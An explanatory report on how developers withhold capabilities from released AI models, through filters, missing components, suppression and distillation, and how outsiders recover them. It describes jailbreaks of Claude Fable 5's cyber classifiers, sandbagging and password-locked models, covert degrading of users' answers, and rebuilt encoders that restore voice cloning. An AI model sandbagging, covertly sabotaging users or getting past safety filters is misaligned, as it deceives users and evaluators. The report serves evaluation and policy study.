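# Restricted capabilities in released AI models, and how well outsiders can recover them

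## What does it mean to withhold a capability from a released model?

AI developers often release products that can do less than the underlying models. In June 2026, Anthropic launched one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. Other developers have released a speech model without the part that copies a new voice, or small models without the large model used to train them.

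Here, a developer withholds a capability when it releases a product that lacks or doesn't show a skill that its model has, or would have had without the restriction. How much of that skill outsiders can recover depends heavily on where it still exists after the release. It may be in the weights that serve the public, in weights that further training has altered, or only in a model that the developer kept.

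### From training to release

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. They "define a model's behaviour", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in which developers set them. In the first, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained as an assistant.

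Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's own attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Many products also include a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The developer can therefore place a restriction in the model's weights or in the software around them.

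Outsiders can access a model through an API or an open-weight release. An API is a programming interface that lets them send requests to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor the traffic and change the safeguards. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's weights, run them privately and alter them. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are public, and users can remove safeguards more easily than they can through an API.

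### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding

A low test score can mean that a model lacks a skill, or that the test failed to bring the skill out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, informally defined two terms to separate these cases. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. A model *possesses* a capability if there is some "reasonable" prompt under which it exhibits that capability, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the skill.

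Their example is translating single French words into English. A tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, because that request contains no French vocabulary. The tester cannot paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt, because the model could then look up each answer, and a good score would show only that it can use a dictionary.

A capability is *hidden* from someone if a prompt exists that brings it out and that person does not know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but not from a developer who knows the right prompt.

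Ordinary models sometimes behave this way without anyone intending it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a milder case, in which models were scored on how well they refrain from unsolicited advice. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 5.91 by default, while comparable models scored 8.0 to 8.9. One short, explicit instruction to hold back raised its score to 9.32. Such a short instruction could hardly have taught the model restraint, so GPT-5 already had the ability but did not show it by default.

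These definitions make it hard to prove that a model lacks a skill, since a prompt that nobody has tried might still bring it out. They also exclude skills that appear only after fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possessing a skill covers what someone could exploit through an API, but not everything available to someone who has the weights. Since they knew of few natural examples, they created password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret password.

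### Five ways to narrow a product

Developers can withhold a capability by putting filters around a model, leaving out tools or components, training the model not to use a skill it has, removing or omitting knowledge, or releasing a smaller model distilled from a larger one.

Filters restrict what a model does without changing its weights. Fable 5 relies on safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests on restricted subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, as a fallback. Anthropic reported at launch that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in all other sessions Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company kept the pairing of a public model and a restricted one for version 5.1 in September. The withheld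 skill is complete and sits in the same weights the public uses for other questions, so an outsider lacks only a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards.

A developer can limit what users do with a released model by leaving out one of its components. Kyutai (2025) released a speech synthesiser that can imitate the voice in a ten-second recording, but withheld direct access to voice cloning to prevent abuse. It left out the voice embedding model, which converts a recording into a numerical description of the voice, and supplied a library of ready-made voices instead. Users can therefore generate speech in many voices but have no official way to specify a new one. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) examined a different synthesiser with a similar missing component and concluded that withholding the encoder had "removed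 a convenience but not the capability".

Much the same holds for a language model that a developer ships without a web browser or a scaffold, because the weights do not change when someone adds one. But if the missing part itself holds the knowledge, as a specialist database would, withholding that part also withholds the skill.

Training can suppress a skill inside a model's weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities. The announcement did not include the method or the size of the effect. The public gets the altered weights, and an outsider cannot tell from a low test score whether the skill is gone or only hidden. In many cases there is reason to suspect it is only hidden, since Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which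 techniques meant to remove dangerous capabilities left them in place, and jailbreaks could often bring them back.

Unlearning goes further and tries to erase specific knowledge from a finished model. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), for example, researchers trained a speech model to forget how particular people sound. This also changes the weights, and traces of the knowledge may remain in them. A developer can instead leave the material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pre-training data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the hazardous capabilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training. If omission works fully, the developer has no model with the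 skill unless it also trained and kept an unfiltered version.

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) announced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion weights. Meta credited their quality to distillation from Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights that it did not release. Any Behemoth capability that Scout and Maverick did not learn therefore stayed unreleased. Meta said Behemoth was still training, and TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* later described repeated postponements, so this was not a safety measure. The released weights contain the same capabilities whatever Meta's reason for withholding Behemoth.

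A product can combine several of these restrictions. Opus 4.7, for instance, had both the training meant to weaken its skills and filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests.

### The recovered fraction

Elicitation is any effort to make a model show the best performance it is capable of, whether through better prompts, a scaffold or fine-tuning. The recovered fraction expresses how much of a restriction such an effort has undone:

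recovered fraction = (score after elicitation − restricted score) / (full score − restricted score)

In an invented example, a restricted product solves 20% of the tasks on a test, and the unrestricted model solves 60%. After elicitation, the product solves 50%. The outsider has gained 30 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the recovered fraction is 30/40, or 0.75.

A value of 0 means elicitation achieved nothing, and 1 means it closed the gap. The fraction can be negative if clumsy fine-tuning damages the model, or above 1 if the outsider teaches the model something that even the unrestricted version could not do. It becomes unreliable when the gap is narrow. With a restricted score of 20% and a full score of 24%, a chance variation of one percentage point in the score after elicitation shifts the fraction by 0.25. All three scores must come from the same test under comparable conditions,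 or the fraction has no clear meaning.

Researchers who build a password-locked model can measure its full score by entering the password, and Greenblatt and colleagues treat that score as the ceiling. An outsider who tests a commercial product usually has only the restricted score and the score after elicitation, which are 20% and 50% in the invented example. The recovered fraction would be 1 if the full score were 50%, but only 0.5 if it were 80%.

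A restricted model's behaviour is weak evidence of what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models so that some underperformed under certain conditions, imitating sandbagging (scoring below one's real ability). A second team could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance, but this requires permission to train the model. Prompts alone establish only a minimum level of ability because, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes, they probe "only what the model chooses to reveal".

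An outsider might also be trying to recover a score that the released weights can no longer reach. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that unless researchers rule out capability loss, elicitation may be an attempt to recover knowledge the model no longer has.

Outsiders also can't measure how much capability a developer withheld from a model by comparing it with a stronger model from the same developer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic conceded Opus 4.7 trailed its unreleased Mythos model. But Opus 4.7 was less capable in general, so the gap between the two combines ordinary differences in ability with any deliberate reduction. To isolate that reduction, outsiders would need a version of Opus 4.7 that had gone through the same training without it, which they don't have.

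Fable and Mythos make a better pair because they share their weights. Even so, someone could use a published Mythos score as the full score only if they could repeat the test under the same conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI performance, argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the testers elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the elicitation affected performance on certain agentic tasks much more than changing the model version.

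### Why outsiders test for recovery

One purpose of trying to recover a withheld capability is to judge what people could get from a product if they wanted to misuse it. The level of skill after elicitation then matters more than the fraction recovered, because a dangerous level is dangerous whether the outsider closed half of the gap or all of it to get there. It also matters little whether the skill was dormant or the outsider taught it from scratch, provided that a misuser could do the same with similar resources.

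The test should match what such a person could do. For a model behind an API, that may mean only prompts and scaffolds. For open weights, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment must include malicious fine-tuning, which goes beyond what Greenblatt and colleagues count as possession. Published weights cannot be recalled, which is a strong reason to do this testing before release.

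The other purpose is to check a developer's account of what it trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the public knows little about how companies develop and safeguard most advanced models, so outsiders often have little evidence beyond that account. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer might hide capabilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid the high emissions of its cars.

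Suppose a company says its product is only a tool that answers one request at a time, not an autonomous agent that plans and carries out long tasks by itself. An outside tester adds scaffolding software, and the product then completes long tasks without help. This shows that the product can act as an agent with the added software, but not that the company trained it to be one. The ability might have come from general training or, if the tester also fine-tuned the model, from that fine-tuning.

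Developers do report skills that they never aimed for. Anthropic wrote that it "did not explicitly train" its models to predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, yet its Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated models dedicated to proteins. Outsiders cannot confirm from the skill alone that it was not explicitly trained. Similarly, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* showed that GPT-5's restraint hid a latent ability that could be recovered, but made no claim about which training had suppressed it, because testing that would require access to the laboratory's training of the model.

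## How do filters and fallback models restrict a product, and how well do they hold?

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a good case study of filters because Anthropic published results for the same weights with and without the public safeguards.

### The path of a request

Fable's cybersecurity filter has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe, a small detector that reads those numbers, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a safety classifier, which is itself a language model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. The probe takes little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway, and the classifier, which takes more, runs only on what the probe flags.

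Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges about hacking and on variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then added examples from its own automated attackers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model takes many steps with software tools, because it thinks these are what make widespread abuse possible.

Anthropic's own apps automatically send blocked requests to the latest Opus model and notify the user. The API refuses them by default and gives a reason. Developers can choose to have Anthropic's servers pass blocked requests to a fallback model instead, and the response then records the switch. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation.

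On cybersecurity tasks, the fallback brings Fable down to roughly the level of Opus 4.8. How much skill this withholds varies widely between tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, a gap of almost 80 percentage points. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos scored 83.8% and Opus 78.1%, a gap of less than six points.

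The restricted score also depends on whether blocked requests fall back to another model. When Anthropic tested a version of Fable that blocked requests without falling back, it made no progress on the company's cyber evaluations. A blocked user can still take the task to Opus 4.8, so Fable's score of zero understates what that user can do with Anthropic's public products.

The filter may act only after the model has started work. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Anthropic found that Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They did so after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300 (a turn is one step of the model's work).

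### The safety margin

Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so a request to find weaknesses in a company's code can look the same whether the programmer wants to repair them or break in. Anthropic therefore sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits. They should allow benign work, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw. The fourth group is low-risk work that could be misused, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them.

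Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that a filter deliberately blocks. Any classifier will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. With a wide margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so fewer harmful requests do. The margin also limits what some jailbreaks achieve, because someone who gets slightly past the filter may only reach material that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. Fable launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

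Filters also flag harmless sessions, and these false alarms can easily outnumber the real ones because most users are not attackers. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 sessions are harmful. A classifier that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces about 2,000 false alarms, or 200 for each real case.

The launch average of fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions is a poor guide for some users. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming, hit a block, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 82.7%, so Fable kept less than a third of Mythos's lead over Opus, though differences this small may be partly due to chance. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, Fable scored 80% and Mythos 80.3%. Anthropic gave no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, where models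 rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task altogether.

Biology users fared worse because Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model quickly, and Fable at first sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but defended the decision. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's realistic alternative was to withhold the new model, which would have left the public with Opus for every request.

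### A limit that users could not see

At launch, Fable also restricted work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that pre-train them or designing specialised chips, without any visible sign to the user. According to the original wording of the system card, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic would make Fable's own answers to these requests less effective rather than fall back to another model. It might alter the prompt, add a steering vector to the model's activations to shift its behaviour, or fine-tune a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

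Anthropic's reasons for the restriction differed from its reasons for hiding it. It was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that technical enforcement "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

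When a product announces each block, an attacker can try different requests and learn where the boundary lies. A visible filter therefore has to be more robust, which takes time and usually means blocking a wider margin of requests. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic said that hiding the limit let it target requests more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms.

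Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported strong objections to the covert limits from people who usually disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

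Within 48 hours, Anthropic apologised, called the hidden limit the wrong trade-off, and replaced it with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It warned that users would see more false alarms. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint, because Anthropic still withholds the same help from outsiders. Mowshowitz considered the visible fallback better even if it triggered ten times as often, because a hidden limit makes everyone who gets a strange answer suspect sabotage.

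A hidden limit also distorts measurements of a model's ability. Suppose the unrestricted model solves 60% of a set of tasks on training language models. The limit applies to half of the tasks, which are as difficult as the other half, and cuts the success rate on them to 20%. An outside tester would measure 40% overall and probably report that as the model's ability. If the fallback were visible, the tester could exclude the flagged tasks and measure about 60% on the rest.

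The same error affects attempts at elicitation. If the tester rewrites the prompts and the score rises from 40% to 60%, the new wording may only have stopped triggering the limit, even though better prompts seem to have brought out a skill the model had not been using. In that case, the gain comes from the software around the model and doesn't show how well the model responds to prompting.

Anthropic's figure of 0.03% is little reassurance for such a tester, because it is an average over all traffic, and someone who measures skill at AI research mostly sends the kind of request the limit was built to catch. Anthropic had at least disclosed that the limit existed, though users could not tell when it applied. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways its users cannot see, so testers of other products have reason to be careful too.

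### Tests before and during the launch

Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It distinguished two kinds of jailbreak. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one blocked task. A universal jailbreak works for most or all tasks in a restricted field, which makes it much more dangerous. The table gives Anthropic's main published results for the cyber safeguards.

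| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or some 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five more seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
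| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |

The institute's result is the most worrying of these because its testers attacked the final launch version and made progress within hours. They could not reliably get Fable to complete a long task, but they were still working on it when the model was released. They cautioned against using the time they needed to judge how robust Fable was compared with other models, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

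By contrast, another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of its harmful single requests. The two findings are compatible because a filter can stop every published attack and still fail against specialists who devise a new one. A test with known jailbreaks therefore mainly indicates how well the product will hold up against people who reuse published methods.

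The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Most of them attacked Opus 4.8, whose probe differs from Fable's. The automated attacker could go back after a block and was tested on Fable itself, so its 5% result is the clearest sign that Fable's filters improved on those of earlier models. However, Anthropic noted that most of the tasks in that test were simple and unrepresentative of real attacks.

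Besides using filters, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many conversations. It says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreak so slow and costly that it can detect the attack before anyone uses it at scale. Tests that only count successful jailbreaks do not measure how well this detection works.

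### The June 2026 bypass and the export controls

On 9 June, the day of the launch, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the warning had come from Amazon, whose chief executive had called the Treasury Secretary about his researchers' results. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that many people at first connected the order with the British findings.

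Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later said that Fable, when used this way, identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both Fable and Mythos for everyone. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

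According to administration sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had declined to fix or withdraw Fable. A source close to the company disputed this, telling Fox Business that the first call had included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

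Anthropic then tested whether the results in Amazon's report required a model like Fable. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached into the safety margin but exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

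Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed. After reading the findings, she wrote that they were "not a jailbreak" but showed capabilities that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). She had received the document from Anthropic, which had a great deal at stake, but she was judging the contents directly.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier aimed at the reported technique, which it says blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block others. Anthropic also wrote that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

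### How much restricted skill came back?

The government and Anthropic were in effect using different baselines. One baseline is what Fable should do when its filter works, so a blocked task counts as zero and Amazon's researchers recovered all of the blocked capability. The researchers gained nothing on these tasks if the baseline is instead what the public could already do with Opus 4.8. The recovered fraction is then undefined, because Opus could find the vulnerabilities too, which makes the restricted and full scores equal and means the formula divides by zero.

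Anthropic's tests therefore support its account of the tasks in the report, but they cannot rule out the officials' broader claim. A bypass that works on easy tasks might also work on hard ones. Testing this would require trying the bypass on tasks that Mythos can do and Opus usually cannot, such as the Firefox test. Opus scores 8.8% on that test and Mythos scores 88.4%, so a score of about 49% for Fable after the bypass would mean a recovered fraction of one half. Anthropic's account of the episode includes no such score.

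The robustness tests before launch have a similar gap. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest that the filter had worked, not that the model lacked the ability. This is a sensible way to test whether a filter can be bypassed, but it shows little about how much of Mythos's additional skill an attacker could then use, because the tasks don't require any of it. Trajectory Labs' exploit came from Opus 4.8 itself, so it could not have shown Mythos-level skill either.

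After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
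- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores combine into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero for capability gain and so rate as informational, however easy or widely known it was. On the officials' account, it would score high for both capability gain and breadth. The British jailbreak is harder to rate. It was broader, producing answers on both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it took specialists several days and worked only some of the time on longer tasks. The institute's interim findings also lack the comparison with weaker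 models needed to score its capability gain.

Capability gain also differs from the share of withheld skill that an outsider recovers. Anthropic illustrates its criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero, because every scanner now detects it. A jailbreak could therefore recover everything that a filter withholds and still be rated harmless if other public models had caught up.

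That is a suitable way to rate danger, but the wrong way to measure whether a restriction works. It also makes it somewhat easier for developers to excuse a failed filter by pointing to competitors.

### The safeguards since July

Anthropic has since narrowed some filters and widened others. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker.

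Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin than Fable 5's because the new version was more capable, yet it reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. These can both happen if the classifier gets better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. The filters still triggered more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that does not rule out that someone had found a less severe one.

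Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released version 5.2 on 9 November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are still the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and keeps its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations with a beneficial use in either field can apply for Mythos.

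## Can outsiders put back a missing tool or component?

After the June bypass of Fable's filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier and deployed it for all users. A developer that leaves a part out of a downloadable model can't respond this way, because anyone who builds a replacement can attach it to their own copy. The restriction therefore depends on how hard the missing part is to rebuild. In one of the best documented cases, rebuilding it took about half an hour of computing.

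### Image generation in Chameleon

In 2024, Meta released Chameleon, a family of models that accept mixed text and images. Meta had also trained Chameleon to produce images, but the downloadable version produced only text. *ANOLE* (Chern, Su et al., 2024) restored image generation by training less than 1% of the model's weights.

Like other language models, Chameleon handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It handles pictures similarly. A separate component converts a picture into a series of tokens, each one a code from a fixed list of about 8,000. To draw a picture, the model has to produce a series of these image tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels.

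The model chooses each new token in its last layer. By that point it has computed a list of numbers, h, that represents what should come next. The output layer holds another list of numbers, w, for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the token's score:

score of token i = wᵢ · h

The higher the score, the more likely the model is to pick that token. If the lists for image tokens contain the wrong values, the model can't pick sensible tokens, even when h represents the right picture.

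Something like this had happened to the public version of Chameleon. The team behind Anole, the restored version, explained its reasoning in *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. The released model could describe pictures in words, which suggested that its earlier layers worked. But the output-layer values for image tokens looked abnormal, "as if noise has been added". The team did not establish the cause.

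The team trained only the part of the output layer that scores image tokens, which has fewer than 40 million of the model's roughly 7 billion weights. Training used 5,859 pictures and took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips. Those four chip-hours would cost $8 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

This small amount of training was enough because the model had already learned the skill in Meta's pre-training, and the team only had to reconnect it. The best evidence is a test in which the team started again from the original Chameleon and trained the same part on four pictures, all of human faces. The resulting model could also draw camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. Four faces can't teach a model what a camel looks like, so that knowledge must already have been in the layers the team didn't train.

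More data helped only a little, for the same reason. Increasing the training set to 30,000 high-quality pictures brought no noticeable improvement. Adding another 100,000 pictures, made with the image generator Midjourney, led to more accurate faces and waterfalls, but the model still left out things named in the prompts, such as a guitar in someone's hands. The team suspected that training the output layer could bring out what the model had already learned but could hardly add anything new.

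When the team trained all of the model's weights instead of only some, using the same settings, the model produced only striped images. Training the whole model with a different objective later improved the pictures, but such gains may reflect new learning as much as recovery. The team also applied the original procedure to a larger Chameleon model, with about 30 billion weights, which drew richer pictures and did about 10% better overall on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts. Since the repair was the same, the larger model had probably learned more about images beforehand.

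Chern and colleagues judged their model's pictures to be of high quality, but they showed only a selection, with the prompts. They did not score the pictures on a benchmark or compare them with pictures from the version that Meta kept, so nobody can calculate from these results what fraction of the original ability they recovered. The results do show that the public weights still contained a usable ability to draw, which an outsider could restore for a few dollars.

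A skill restored this way lacks the safeguards that a developer might have released with it. Chern and colleagues warned that they had not trained Anole to avoid harmful images. Meta's licence banned users from enabling disabled functions, but nothing in the weights enforced the ban.

### Three speech models without an encoder

Meta restricted what Chameleon could output. Some developers of speech models have instead removed an input component, the encoder, which converts a recording of someone's voice into numbers that represent how they sound. The rest of the model uses those numbers to speak new text in that voice.

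*Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a speech model from the French company Mistral. Its encoder divides speech into 12.5 frames per second and represents each frame with 37 numbers, called tokens, one for the words and 36 for the sound. A three-second clip therefore becomes about 1,400 tokens, which nobody could guess by hand.

Developers can't remove everything that would help an outsider. The release has to include the decoder, which turns the numbers representing a voice back into sound, because the product can't produce audio without it. Users also need the numbers for at least a few approved voices. An outsider can use the decoder to test whether a set of numbers produces the right voice. If the original recordings of the approved voices are available, the outsider can also match them with their numbers and use the pairs as worked examples.

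#### MegaTTS 3

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released MegaTTS 3 in 2025 without its encoder, citing "security issues" in the model's documentation. Researchers could instead submit recordings of up to 24 seconds, and ByteDance would publish the encoder's numerical output after checking that the voices raised no safety concerns.

In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user named twpc asked ByteDance to reconsider, arguing that the open-source community could help find and fix vulnerabilities if it had the whole system. That is a good argument about ordinary software flaws, but it doesn't fit this case very well. An encoder that works as intended still lets people copy a voice without permission, so there may be no flaw to fix.

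An outsider known as ACoderPassBy has since supplied an encoder. The public demonstration *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning* uses it to copy voices from recordings that visitors upload. According to the demonstration page, the result "works pretty well for some specific use-cases" but is by no means the best way to clone a voice. This is an informal opinion without measurements, although visitors can hear the results.

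#### Kyutai TTS

The French laboratory Kyutai said in May 2025 that it would provide access to its voice cloning model "in a controlled way". But it released Kyutai TTS in July without the voice embedding model, its version of the encoder. Kyutai withheld the model to prevent people from cloning voices without the speaker's consent, and it invited volunteers to add their own voices to its library of hundreds of ready-made ones.

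Kyutai withheld a component instead of using watermarks, which are inaudible marks that identify speech as artificial. It rejected watermarks because users of an open model can easily switch them off. In its early experiments, Kyutai could also remove every watermark used by existing speech models by passing the sound through Mimi, its own audio compression system.

jspaulsen, in *Unmute Encoder*, published a replacement for the missing part. It has about 100 million weights, and jspaulsen trained it to reproduce the numbers that Kyutai had published for its ready-made voices. This was a small project. Training lasted 500 steps and went through the data about 83 times, so each pass took only six steps. The library that Kyutai offered in place of cloning had become the training data for a cloning tool.

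It is unclear how well the replacement works. jspaulsen reported one figure from training, but no listening test or measure of how closely the cloned voices resemble the originals. Because the replacement was trained on so few examples, it might work well on voices like those in the library and badly on others.

A proper test would be fairly simple, because Kyutai measured its complete system, which scored 77.1 for speaker similarity in English and 78.7 in French. If the closest ready-made voice to a given person scored 40 in English and a clone made with the replacement scored 65 (both invented numbers), the recovered fraction would be (65 − 40) / (77.1 − 40), or about 0.67.

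#### Voxtral TTS

Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. Its announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), said that a model "with several reference voices" was available as open weights, while customers could record their own voice in Mistral's online studio. The announcement didn't explain the difference. Mistral may have withheld the encoder because it worried about abuse, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, since it charges for the online service. Mistral also offers cloned voices in the newer Voxtral TTS 3.

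Readers of Mistral's results could easily miss that Voxtral's public weights lack the encoder needed to copy a voice from a recording. In blind comparisons, listeners preferred Voxtral to a competing ElevenLabs model 68.4% of the time when both had to copy a voice from a short clip, but only 58.3% of the time when each used its company's standard voices. Someone who downloads the public weights can't repeat the voice-copying test. Without the encoder, any attempt to supply a recording fails with an error, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*.

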